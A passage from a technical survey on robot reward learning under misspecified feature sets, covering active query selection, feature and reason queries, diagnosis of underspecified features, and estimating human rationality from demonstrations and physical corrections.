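With a correct model, active selection halved the error compared with random inputs. When the model lacked a term so small that the curve looks almost unchanged without it, active selection did slightly worse than random inputs. When the missing term was large, active selection's error was 44 times as high as that of random inputs, though it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.197.

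The last column shows Sugiyama's remedy, which weights each measurement by how common that input will be in use, divided by how often the program chose it, and selects inputs with this weighting in mind. The weighted method beat random inputs on all eight realistic data sets tested, while the standard method failed to do so on five. Bach's *Active Learning for Misspecified Generalized Linear Models* (2006) extended the analysis to a family of models that includes the logistic formula behind Bradley-Terry. Weighting cannot add $x^3$ to the model, but it helps the program find the least wrong answer the model can give for the inputs that will be common in use. Sugiyama notes that if the model is badly wrong, even the best choice of inputs will not give good results.

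Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested information gain itself, including on preferences. Their simulated people chose between accepting a gamble and keeping what they had, with 200 gambles in all. The learner assumed that people maximize expected utility. When this was true, choosing questions by information gain identified the best-fitting model sooner than choosing them at random. In a second set of simulations, people followed cumulative prospect theory, a more realistic account of risky choice, with parameters that no version of expected utility could imitate. Over 100 questions and 1,000 simulations, information gain led to systematically worse predictions than random questions. The excess error tended to be larger when the learner's best model was further from the truth.

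Having the learner assume noisier answers reduced the damage. In a regression test, raising the assumed noise tenfold almost eliminated the disadvantage of active selection. To find out why, Sloman and colleagues kept the inputs the learner would have chosen under the lower noise level and changed only the assumed noise. The improvement was nearly the same, so it came from less confident predictions and not from better inputs. This is of limited help to a robot, which has to pick one route however unsure it is. In the three-route example, a lower $\beta$ would slow the learning, but repeated "A or C?" questions would still drive $s$ to zero.

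Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, split the error into parts. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best function that the model can express, and $\hat f$ the one it has learned. Averaged over the inputs that will occur in use,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f - f^*)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar f - f^*)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\bigr] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\bigr].$$

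The first term is the error due to the missing part, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second is the distance between what the program learned and the best it could have learned. The third is positive when these two errors point the same way, which amplifies the total error, and negative when they offset each other, which Tang and colleagues call de-amplification.

Their simplest test fits a straight line to the curve $1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$ for $x$ between $-4$ and 4. With enough random measurements, the fitted line approaches the best possible one, and the squared error approaches 5.7. Maximizing information gain selects the two ends of the range, because measurements there determine a straight line most precisely. The line through the ends lies far below the middle of the curve, and its squared error is 34.1. The second term accounts for all of the extra 28.4. The third is zero here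 because the best line's errors, multiplied by the values of any other line, average to zero.

Tang and colleagues ran this test with ten measurements and 20 repetitions. The average error of information gain stayed above that of random selection, both for this curve and for one with an added cubic term, and it varied a great deal. They then multiplied information gain by a factor that favors representative inputs, meaning inputs that resemble those the model will meet in use. A further version also tries to pick inputs where more data would offset the model's error. It considers only inputs where the current prediction differs strongly from that of a stand-in for the best model. (The size of that difference does not reveal whether the two errors point the same way, so the experiments support this rule better than the theory does.)

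With suitable settings, the combined rule beat random selection on both curves, but with a low weight on representativeness it did worse on the cubic curve. In a test of locating two sound sources, one setting of the rule beat information gain but did worse than random selection. Tang and colleagues have no systematic way to choose the settings.

Across these experiments, active selection does worse than random selection when the model lacks something that affects the answers, the chosen questions are unlike the situations in which the program will use what it learns, and there are enough answers for systematic error to outweigh random error. However, the experiments measure predictions across all inputs, and a robot can predict badly and still pick the best route. The closest evidence on behavior is still the rising regret in Mehta and Losey's robot-arm experiment.

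### Modeling errors that cancel out

Some errors in the model of the person do less harm than this. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied a program that has the right features but is wrong about which options the person had. Their example is a shopper who doesn't notice the cheaper peanuts and so buys expensive ones in a flashy package. A program that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

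They simulated people who demonstrated paths through grids containing lava, with 24 cases for each type of error. They measured regret against a program that knew the person's real options, so a negative value means that the error happened to help. The median regret was zero for every type, but the averages differed:

| Best demonstration | Program's assumed options compared with the real ones | Mean regret |
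|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | Too few | 0.04 |
| Available to the person | Too many | −0.04 |
| Available to the person | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| Unavailable to the person | Too many | 0.228 |
| Unavailable to the person | Some missing, some added | 2.059 |

Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows mirror each other. If the person would give the same demonstration from either set of options, swapping the real set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is exactly zero.

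For the type of error in the last row, regret went as high as 24.7. In a separate example of this error, a person has only bad paths to choose from and picks the least bad one. The program wrongly assumes that shorter paths with less lava were available, so the chosen path looks like the worst option, and the program concludes that the person wants long paths and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst type of error less likely.

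The effect of a missing feature does not cancel out in this way. As long as routes with more laptop clearance are also slower, every choice made to protect the laptop lowers the speed weight.

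## Asking which of the listed features matter

A comparison shows which route a person prefers but not why. If someone picks a slow route to protect a laptop, the program may conclude that they dislike speed. To address this, several groups of researchers have built reward-learning programs that ask for the reason. These programs mostly learn faster than those that ask only for comparisons. In nearly all of these methods, however, the reason has to be a feature already on the program's list.

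### Asking for the reason behind a choice

Researchers had already used questions about features to train classifiers and to teach robots skills. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, extended them to reward learning. In their method, the person compares two trajectories of a simulated car and then names the feature most responsible for the preference. The probability that a person with weights $w$ names feature $k$ is

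$$P(k \mid Q, w) = \frac{e^{\beta_F\, w_k\,|\Delta\Phi_k|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_F\, w_i\,|\Delta\Phi_i|}}.$$

A feature is a likely answer if it has a large weight and the two trajectories differ a lot in it. The coefficient $\beta_F$ plays the same role as $\beta$ does for comparisons, but people may be better or worse at naming reasons than at choosing, so it has its own value. The formula uses the size of the difference but keeps the sign of the weight, which makes a strongly disliked feature the least likely answer. It therefore works as intended only if the designer defines every feature so that more of it is better. (When Basu and colleagues estimated $\beta_F$ from people's answers, they took the absolute value of the whole product, which avoids the problem.)

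If the person chooses trajectory $c$ and names feature $k$, the program multiplies its belief by both probabilities:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(c \mid Q, w)\,P(k \mid Q, w)\,b(w).$$

This update treats the choice and the reason as independent once the weights are known, so a person who picks the wrong trajectory can still give a useful reason. Basu and colleagues also mention a stricter model, in which the named feature must be consistent with the choice.

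Naming one feature out of seven can provide up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing between two trajectories. Asking for a reason can also make a useless comparison informative. In the example of the three routes past the laptop, route B beats route C by 0.1 on both listed features, speed and closeness to the table, so "B or C?" scored zero. If the program also asks why, and people answer without error, someone whose weight on speed is above one half will name speed, and anyone else will name closeness. If all weights are equally likely at the start, the question now provides 1.00 bit, as much as the best comparison without a reason.

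Basu and colleagues tested the method on driving preferences. Their seven features covered the car's position in the lane, its distance from the road edge, its heading, its distance from other cars, its speed, a preference for the right lane, and a penalty for reversing. The program used volume removal to pick questions from a pool of 7,000. Across 20 simulated true rewards and up to 40 questions, adding the feature query made the program's belief about the reward more accurate and lowered regret, with both perfect and noisy answers. When the simulated people named features more randomly than the program predicted, the results were at worst about as good as with comparisons alone.

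Asking for a reason also seems to have improved the comparisons. In a pilot study, the estimated $\beta$ for comparisons was 1.6 when people only compared trajectories and 5.65 when they also named a feature. For a reward difference of one unit, people would pick the better trajectory 83 percent of the time at the first value and more than 99 percent at the second. The choice of trajectories may explain part of the improvement, because the program with feature queries tended to choose pairs that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are probably easier to compare.

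In the main study, ten students answered 20 questions of each type. The program learned one reward from each set of answers, and the students compared the resulting trajectories in ten new traffic scenes. They chose the trajectory from the reward learned with feature queries 74 percent of the time. The students judged by their own preferences, which the seven features may not have fully covered, so feature queries can probably help even when the list is imperfect.

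### Letting people skip the question

People can't always say which feature decided their choice, so Basu and colleagues simulated people who answered "I don't know" whenever the formula gave all the features nearly the same probability. After that answer, the program learned only from the choice of trajectory. For one true reward, averaged over 100 runs, this raised the probability that the program assigned to the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. The total probability of all weightings close to the true one rose from 0.6 to at least 0.8.

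Basu and colleagues then built skipping into the program's model of the person, so that it could avoid questions people were likely to skip. The probability of the true weights fell to 0.003, and the program did about as badly as it would have without any feature queries, although a more accurate model of the person should have helped. They suspect that volume removal works poorly with this model of skipping. They tested only one true reward, so the effect may not be general.

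A person might also skip the question because the real reason for their choice isn't on the list. The model cannot predict such a skip because the program doesn't represent that reason. The program would still learn from the choice that came with the skip and explain that choice by the listed features.

### Asking only about changes that could affect the plan

Volume removal scores a feature query by how much it reveals about the weights, even if the answer wouldn't change the robot's behavior. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) instead selects queries by whether the answer could affect what the robot does. The robot knows its task but might change other things while doing it. A feature here is a part of the world's state, such as whether a door is open. The robot asks whether the user minds if a feature changes, and leaves that feature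 alone until the user gives permission.

In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty. If the carpet is off limits, the robot can push one of two boxes aside and open a door, or it can walk all the way around the boxes and open the same door. The building also contains a third box and another closed door, but the best path doesn't involve them, whatever the user allows.

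Zhang and colleagues call a policy "dominating" if it is the best for some combination of permissions. A feature is worth asking about only if at least one dominating policy changes it. The carpet, the two boxes and the door on the way to the switch meet this condition, but the third box and the other closed door do not. To find the relevant features, the planner first assumes the robot may change anything and finds the best policy. It then locks the features this policy changes and plans again, and continues with other combinations until no new features turn up. The four relevant features can be locked or unlocked in 16 combinations, and a pruning rule lets the planner skip 11.

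A user may be willing to answer a question about only a few features, so the robot has to choose a set $Q$ of fixed size. Let $C$ be the set of features that the user would in fact allow it to change, and let $u(Q, C)$ be the value of the best policy available to the robot after it has asked about $Q$. The maximum regret of the question is

$$\text{MR}(Q) = \max_{Q',\,C}\,\bigl[u(Q', C) - u(Q, C)\bigr].$$

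The maximum regret of a question $Q$ is the most the robot could lose by asking $Q$ when a different question $Q'$ of the same size would have been better. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which doesn't require estimating how likely the user is to say yes.

The criterion accounts for how much each permission is worth. In one variant of the problem, the user may let the robot open a door provided that it closes the door again. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so permission to leave it open is worth little. With this criterion, the robot asks whether it may open the door at all and whether it may walk on the carpet, whereas a greedy heuristic uses both parts of the question on the door.

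Zhang and colleagues also ran 1,500 simulated trials in a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their method matched an exhaustive search, and its advantage over the greedy heuristic was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), deals with robots that know of no safe policy at the start. The robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves none exists.

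Leaving unknown features alone is cautious, but it protects only features in the robot's description of the world. If the description doesn't include a cat, the robot can't protect the cat or ask about it. A listed feature may still stand in for the missing one. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out that an open door can let a cat escape. A user who worries about this can refuse to let the robot leave the door open, and the robot doesn't need to know why. But this works only if every way of harming the cat involves a listed feature.

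### Reasons in the person's own words

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, use the example of choosing mushrooms described by texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell. A person picks the better of two mushrooms and also compares them feature by feature, for example by saying which one's color they prefer. The person then describes in words which features mattered.

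The method also uses what the description leaves out. If someone mentions only color and shape, Peng and colleagues assume that weight didn't affect that choice. The program can then swap the weights of the two mushrooms, keep the person's answer, and use the result as a new comparison. If the person mentions just one of the six features, swapping the other five in every combination gives up to 31 extra comparisons from one answer.

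In simulations, the program learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than it needed with plain comparisons. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward. Peng and colleagues also tested the method on flight booking, with eight features and descriptions that people had written in everyday language. The language model GPT-4 converted each description into a one or a zero for each feature. The method again beat plain comparisons.

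Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, 12 for each type of question, to answer 30 questions about mushrooms. The results followed the same pattern as in the simulations. People who compared features without writing reasons found it harder to describe their preferences than people who only compared mushrooms. People who compared features and also wrote reasons did not find it significantly harder. This is odd, because writing reasons was extra work, and with groups of 12 it may come from differences between the people in each group. The researchers also gave participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so participants weren't using their own tastes and had no reasons outside the list of features.

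The swapping rule could have a useful side effect when a feature is missing. Suppose someone prefers route C to route B because C stays away from the laptop, and the language model finds no listed feature in that sentence. Speed and closeness to the table then both count as irrelevant. The program adds one comparison with the speeds swapped, one with the closeness values swapped, and one with both swapped. Together with the original, these form two pairs of exact opposites, so they favor neither feature and only pull both weights toward zero. The program would not infer from this choice that the person prefers slow routes. If the language model instead matched the sentence to the nearest listed feature, that error would return. Either way, the program would discard the information about the laptop. Peng and colleagues did not test this case, but they acknowledge that matching words to features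 is difficult in practice.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, do not use an explicit list of features. They want to prevent the reward model from learning the wrong feature. Suppose every question shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A neural network can fit these answers perfectly by rewarding the color red. A short reason, such as "the box is larger", could prevent this.

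Their method represents everything as vectors. A trainable network turns each trajectory $\xi$ into a vector $z(\xi)$. A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. The reward is the product $z(\xi)\cdot\theta$, and the method splits it into a part along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$z(\xi)\cdot\theta = \underbrace{\frac{(z(\xi)\cdot\psi)(\psi\cdot\theta)}{\|\psi\|^2}}_{\text{explained by the reason}} + \underbrace{z_\perp(\xi)\cdot\theta}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

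Training adjusts the network so that the explained part alone predicts the person's choice. A strict version also makes the remainder as similar as possible for the two trajectories. A looser version only favors a larger difference in the explained part than in the remainder.

To test the method, Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on tasks in which a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same color. They then swapped the colors and measured how often the learned reward ranked two trajectories correctly. These are the results of the strict version after training on two tasks:

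| Test with swapped colors | Comparisons only | Reasons without the split | Reasons with the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the larger cube (object positions as input) | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.820 |
| Place the larger cube (object positions as input) | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.940 |
| Pick up the larger cube (camera images as input) | 0.167 | 0.290 | 0.707 |
| Push the larger cube (camera images as input) | 0.673 | 0.813 | 0.987 |

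Adding the reasons as an extra training signal improved accuracy much less than using them to split the reward. But splitting the reward didn't always help. With four training tasks and object positions as input, the strict version was less accurate than comparisons alone at pulling the larger cube (0.860 against 0.907). The looser version did better than the strict one when reasons varied from question to question and a misleading background color replaced the cube color. Its accuracy was 0.793 and 0.900 on two tasks, compared with 0.367 and 0.227 for comparisons alone. Not every answer needs a reason. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with one, the strict version still reached an accuracy of 0.783 at picking up the larger cube.

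Since any sentence can be encoded as a vector, a person could give "it stays away from the laptop" as a reason even if no designer had thought of laptops. If the trajectory data include the laptop's position, the network could in principle learn to measure clearance along that direction. But if the vectors for the reason and the task are at right angles, $\psi\cdot\theta$ is zero and the reason cannot affect the reward. The experiments don't show how well the method would handle an unexpected reason, because Hwang and colleagues had no human participants and generated every reason from the known causes of the simulated preferences. They leave the question of when to ask for a reason to future work.

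### Finding the features that demonstrations taught badly

A robot can also work out which listed features it knows too little about and name them to the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, do this with demonstrations in which a person guides the arm by hand. Suppose the demonstrated routes pass the laptop at widely varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The model of the demonstrations gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

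$$P(\xi \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)\Bigr).$$

Only the product $\beta_i w_i$ affects the probability, so the robot can't tell indifference ($w_i = 0$) from inattention ($\beta_i = 0$) without asking.

To decide what to ask about, the robot calculates the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of each feature across the demonstrations. A feature that the person controlled carefully should vary little, and a neglected one should vary a lot. But features have different natural ranges, so Merker and colleagues first simulate demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features. This shows how much each feature typically varies with and without attention. For a candidate set $S$ of underspecified features, Bayes' rule then gives

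$$P(S \mid \sigma^2) \propto P(S)\prod_{i \in S} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{neglected})\prod_{i \notin S} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{attended}).$$

The robot picks the most probable set, tells the person it is uncertain about those features, and asks for demonstrations that focus on them. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named features a high coefficient and the others a low one. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

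In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, the method did better than requests about randomly chosen features whenever one feature was underspecified. Neglecting a feature did not always do much harm. For example, demonstrators who ignored the cup's height but attended to the other three features could still produce routes that did well on height.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. They gave demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the arm carry out its current plan, and after the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. On a scale from zero to one, the reward of the learned behavior rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the arm.

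Much of this difference comes from how the program weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted all demonstrations the same way, those that followed an explanation lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. So naming a feature helped largely because it justified the program's assumption about what the person was attending to.

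The explanation was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could. The standard deviation of laptop distance across participants was 0.137 with the explanation and 0.062 without guidance. Workload did not differ significantly between the conditions. Only five of the twelve participants preferred the explanation, and another five preferred to watch the arm's plan.

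### Using the diagnosis to choose comparisons

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons instead of requesting more demonstrations. Ordinary active learning starts from the belief that the demonstrations produced, so the program has to spend its first questions correcting that belief's errors. Merker and colleagues edit the belief before the first question. They approximate it with a normal distribution and treat three groups of features differently:

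| Group of features | Starting estimate of the weight | Starting certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Zero | None |
| Probably irrelevant | Zero | Comparable to the well-taught features, but lower if the relevance check was less sure |

A language model does the relevance check by voting ten times on each feature. Information gain then favors comparisons that vary the underspecified features.

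The 13.0 percent improvement after five questions is an average over the coffee scene and a second scene in which the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove. After ten questions, the average improvement was 11.3 percent. The largest improvement in any configuration was 30.8 percent, after four questions in the stove scene, where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a nearby person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than ordinary active learning but worse than the full method. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding misleading evidence about the underspecified features.

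Merker and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had neglected distance to the cat, the arm still carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions with ordinary active learning than with the new method.

The robot can also tell the person which feature a question is about. In the study, twelve people answered ten questions for each of two tasks with and without the edited belief, and with and without this explanation, in all four combinations. Both the edited belief and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward, and the two together helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The explanation also lowered reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants reported less physical demand than people who had given demonstrations by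 hand in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7), but their overall workload was not significantly lower.

Explanations had mixed effects in the simulations. When Merker and colleagues added them to ordinary active learning, the learned reward leveled off at a worse result than it did without them in every setting. If people attend only to laptop distance, their answers don't show how to balance it against the other features, and its weight can grow too large. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest. Without an explanation, the simulated people attended to all features equally well, which real people probably can't do. This may be why the explanation helped the participants more.

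### What a wrong diagnosis costs

In both studies with participants, the researchers supplied a correct diagnosis. In the simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions*, the detector sometimes flags a well-taught feature as underspecified. The program then resets that feature's weight to zero and loses what the demonstrations taught about it. The robot starts out behaving worse than it would with the right diagnosis, and it catches up only when the answers have replaced the lost information. In the coffee scene, these errors were frequent enough to lower the average results.

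Overlooking an underspecified feature could be harder to fix. The program would keep a confident but unfounded estimate of the feature's weight, and the comparisons that could correct it would score low on information gain.

A missing feature could cause a wrong diagnosis. Suppose people steer around a laptop that stands in a different place each time, and laptop distance is not on the list. The detours make speed or height vary between demonstrations, so the detector might flag speed as underspecified. The robot would then erase what it had learned about speed and tell the person it was uncertain about speed, although the laptop had caused the variation. Merker and colleagues did not test this, because the list in their experiments always contained every relevant feature.

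### Reasons that are not on the list

A program can look for features that its current model lacks if it has a longer list in reserve. In *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (Gopalakrishnan and Soni, 2020), the program starts with an empty model and a catalog of 200 features, about 20 of which matter to a simulated user. Every item the program shows has four of these features. The user rates the item and names the features they liked or disliked, and the program adds those to its model. When it scores a possible question, it includes a bonus for features the user has not yet seen, with a larger bonus for common ones.

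Random selection also did quite well in Gopalakrishnan and Soni's tests because it keeps bringing up new features, but it was less accurate than the scored selection. It fell further behind as the catalog grew and fewer of its features mattered. The bonus relies on the program knowing which catalog features each item contains, so the program cannot give a bonus for a feature that is not in the catalog.

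When the real reason isn't on any list, the effect of a feature query depends on how people respond. In the example from the previous section, the program assigns a probability of 0.75 to the correct speed weight, 0.7, and 0.25 to the wrong weight, 0.4. The person picks route C over route A because of the laptop. With $\beta = 1$, this choice lowers the probability of the correct weight to 0.72. The program then asks which listed feature was most responsible, with $\beta_F = 1$.

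If the person sets the laptop aside and thinks only about speed and closeness to the table, they are more likely to name speed, which matters more to them. That answer brings the probability of the correct weight back to 0.75. In Basu and colleagues' formula, removing one possible answer does not change the relative odds of the others, so a person who answers according to the formula still gives useful evidence about the listed features. But someone who has just chosen C may instead name a listed feature that fits that choice. Route C is closer to the table than route A, so they might say "closeness", and that probability would fall to 0.69.

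Sometimes none of the listed features explains the person's choice. "B or C?" has a positive score now that the program also asks for reasons, so the program may ask it. Suppose the person picks C because it avoids the laptop. The only reasons they can give are speed and closeness to the table, and C is worse than B on both.

### A "none of these" option

An extra answer, "none of these", would let the person report that the feature behind their choice isn't listed. The program could then set the comparison aside instead of explaining it by a listed feature. In the version of the example without errors, it would stay with route A and avoid the loss of 0.10 in true reward. It still wouldn't take route C, because it wouldn't have learned what the missing feature was. But the answer would identify two routes that differ in that feature, and it would be more direct evidence of a missing feature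 than a low estimate of $\beta$, which can have other causes.

It is less clear how the program should use the answer "none of these" when it updates the weights. A designer could add it to the formula as one more feature with a fixed contribution. The answer would then be more probable under weightings where the listed features contribute little to the difference between the routes. As a result, an answer about the laptop would change the program's estimate of the speed weight.

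Ignoring the comparison avoids this error, but an answer that leaves the belief unchanged adds nothing to a question's score. A program that predicted such answers would therefore tend to avoid the questions that produce them, just as Basu and colleagues' program was meant to avoid questions that people would skip. Searching for missing features would require asking more of those questions.

The wording of the question would matter too. Suppose the person's weight on laptop clearance is 0.3 instead of 1. They still prefer C to A, by 0.86 to 0.76. Speed favors A by 0.35, while clearance favors C by 0.30 and closeness favors C by 0.15. If the program asks which feature made the biggest difference, the correct answer is speed, so the person wouldn't report the missing feature. If it asks for the main reason in favor of C, the correct answer is clearance, which isn't listed, so the person would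 choose "none of these". People might also choose this option because several features mattered together or because they didn't recognize the program's name for a feature.

None of these experiments appears to have offered people such an option, and it would have been of little use in most of them. Peng and colleagues supplied the reward functions, and Merker and colleagues told participants the four goals of the task, all of which were on the robot's list. The ten students in the driving study did judge by their own preferences. They could skip a feature query, but they could not say that their reason was missing from the list, and Basu and colleagues do not report why people skipped. A direct test would remove one feature from the list, as Mehta and Losey did with simulated people, and compare how often real people choose "none of these" when the routes differ in that feature and when they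 do not.

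## Detecting that no hypothesis fits the person's input

A person who answers "none of these" tells the program that its list is incomplete. Without that option, the program has to infer this from ordinary choices, demonstrations and corrections. Bayes' rule alone can't show this, because it only compares weightings with one another. To find out whether any of them is right, the program needs something else to compare them with.

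The rationality coefficient $\beta$ can indicate when no hypothesis fits the person's input. When $\beta$ is zero, the model predicts random behavior, and a weighting that explains the input should predict it better than that. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* extended it to demonstrations and introduced the term "situational confidence" for the estimated $\beta$. A low value means that the robot should not rely on its explanation of the person's input.

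### A joint belief about the weights and beta

Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Here the program keeps a belief about $\beta$ and the weights together. After a demonstration $\xi$, it updates that belief by

$$b_{\text{new}}(w,\beta) \propto P(\xi \mid w,\beta)\,b(w,\beta), \qquad P(\xi \mid w,\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_w(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R_w(\xi')}}.$$

The sum runs over the routes the person could have demonstrated. (Bobu and colleagues write their formulas with costs, so the signs here are reversed.) A high $\beta$ makes any route much worse than the best one under $w$ very improbable, so a low $\beta$ best fits a demonstration that looks poor under every weighting the program considers.

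This works only if all weight vectors have the same length. The probability depends on the product of $\beta$ and the weights, so doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves it unchanged. Without a fixed length, the program could explain the same input with a low $\beta$ and large weights or with a high $\beta$ and small ones, so the value of $\beta$ would be uninformative. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the length at one. In the example of the three routes past the laptop, requiring the two weights to sum to 1 serves the same purpose.

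The program raises an alarm if the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$ for every weighting:

$$\arg\max_\beta\, b(\beta \mid w) < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } w.$$

When the robot detects that no hypothesis fits the input, it can stop and ask for help, or it can ignore the input. Even without explicit detection, a low $\beta$ limits how much the input changes the robot's belief about the weights. When $\beta$ is zero, every weighting gives the demonstration the same probability, so the belief does not change.

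The 2020 extension tested this on a seven-joint robot arm that carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot's reward model had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. To make the calculation manageable, the researchers used 1,500 sample routes, 19 weightings of the features and nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100. Twelve people guided the arm by hand.

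When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the correct weighting with a high $\beta$. The belief peaked at $\beta = 100$ after one clean demonstration, but at about 1 when all twelve were combined, because two people had come too close to the laptop. The researchers also asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, although distance from the body was not a listed feature. In that case, the belief spread almost evenly over the weightings and concentrated at the lowest values of $\beta$.

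### Estimating beta from a push

A robot has to interpret a push while its arm is still moving, and the joint belief over $\beta$ and the weights takes too long to calculate. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate $\beta$ first, without using the weights.

The push $u$ consists of the torques the person adds at the arm's joints. The program bends the planned route $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push to get a new route $\xi_H$, and calculates how the listed features change. It then searches for $u^*$, the push that would have changed those features by the same amount with the least effort. If that change was all the person wanted, they had no reason to push harder than $u^*$.

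All pushes that produce the same feature change have the same reward under any given weighting, so the weights drop out of the comparison and only effort remains. The model makes a push less probable the more effort it takes. A Gaussian approximation around $u^*$ gives

$$\log P(u \mid \beta) \approx -\beta\bigl(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\bigr) + \frac{k}{2}\log\beta + \text{constant},$$

where $k$ is the dimension of the action, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. The first term penalizes a high $\beta$ if the person wasted effort. The second term favors a high $\beta$, because the pushes of a reliable person cluster tightly around $u^*$. The probability is highest where the derivative, $-(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2) + k/(2\beta)$, equals zero. The estimate is therefore

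$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\bigl(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\bigr)}.$$

Suppose height above the table is the only listed feature, and only the downward part of a push affects it. Someone pushes with 3 units of effort downward and 1 sideways. The squared effort is 10, and the smallest push with the same effect on height has a squared effort of 9, so the gap is 1 and $\hat\beta = 7/2 = 3.5$. If they instead push 1 unit downward and 3 sideways, the robot's one feature can't account for most of the push, so the gap is 9 and $\hat\beta$ is 0.39.

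The formula can also make a firm push look less reliable than a gentle one in the same direction. Doubling the first push in both directions quadruples the gap and lowers the estimate to 0.88, although the person's aim was just as good.

### Learning less from a push that doesn't fit

Let $\Delta\Phi = \Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)$ be the change in the listed features. Earlier methods for learning from pushes add $\alpha\,\Delta\Phi$ to the weights, where $\alpha$ is a step size. If a push brings the cup closer to the table, these methods increase the weight on closeness to the table, regardless of why the person pushed.

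Bobu and colleagues add a factor $g$ between zero and one:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\, g\, \Delta\Phi, \qquad g = \frac{p\, e^{w_{\text{new}}\cdot\Delta\Phi}}{p\, e^{w_{\text{new}}\cdot\Delta\Phi} + (1-p)\,c\,e^{-\nu\|\Delta\Phi\|^2}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability, given $\hat\beta$, that the listed features explain the push. The second term in the denominator covers the other possibility, in which the feature change is random scatter around the planned route. The number $\nu$ sets the width of that scatter, and $c$ is its normalizing constant. Since $w_{\text{new}}$ appears on both sides, the program solves the equation numerically.

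If $p$ is 1, then $g$ is 1 and the robot makes the full update, while if $p$ is zero, the weights don't change. When $g$ is 0.1, a push that would have raised a weight by 0.40 raises it by only 0.04. The robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted, but it loses less of what it had already learned.

### Tests with people

To find out how $\hat\beta$ relates to $p$, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a robot arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path. They asked each person to change either the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its tilt. The robot did not learn during this test. Afterwards, the researchers calculated $\hat\beta$ for each push with different feature lists, so the same push could count as explained with one list and unexplained with another.

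Explained pushes had a significantly higher $\hat\beta$ than unexplained ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The estimates for unexplained pushes were close to zero, while those for explained pushes varied widely because some people were better at correcting the arm than others. Bobu and colleagues fitted a distribution to each group and used both to calculate $p$ for new pushes. They did this separately for each feature, because people often change several features by accident.

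The same data contain evidence of unintended learning. Even the unexplained pushes changed the listed features by amounts too large to ignore, and a robot using the full update would have learned from all of them. For example, if a person pushes the arm away from their body and the push also lowers the arm, the robot learns to stay closer to the table.

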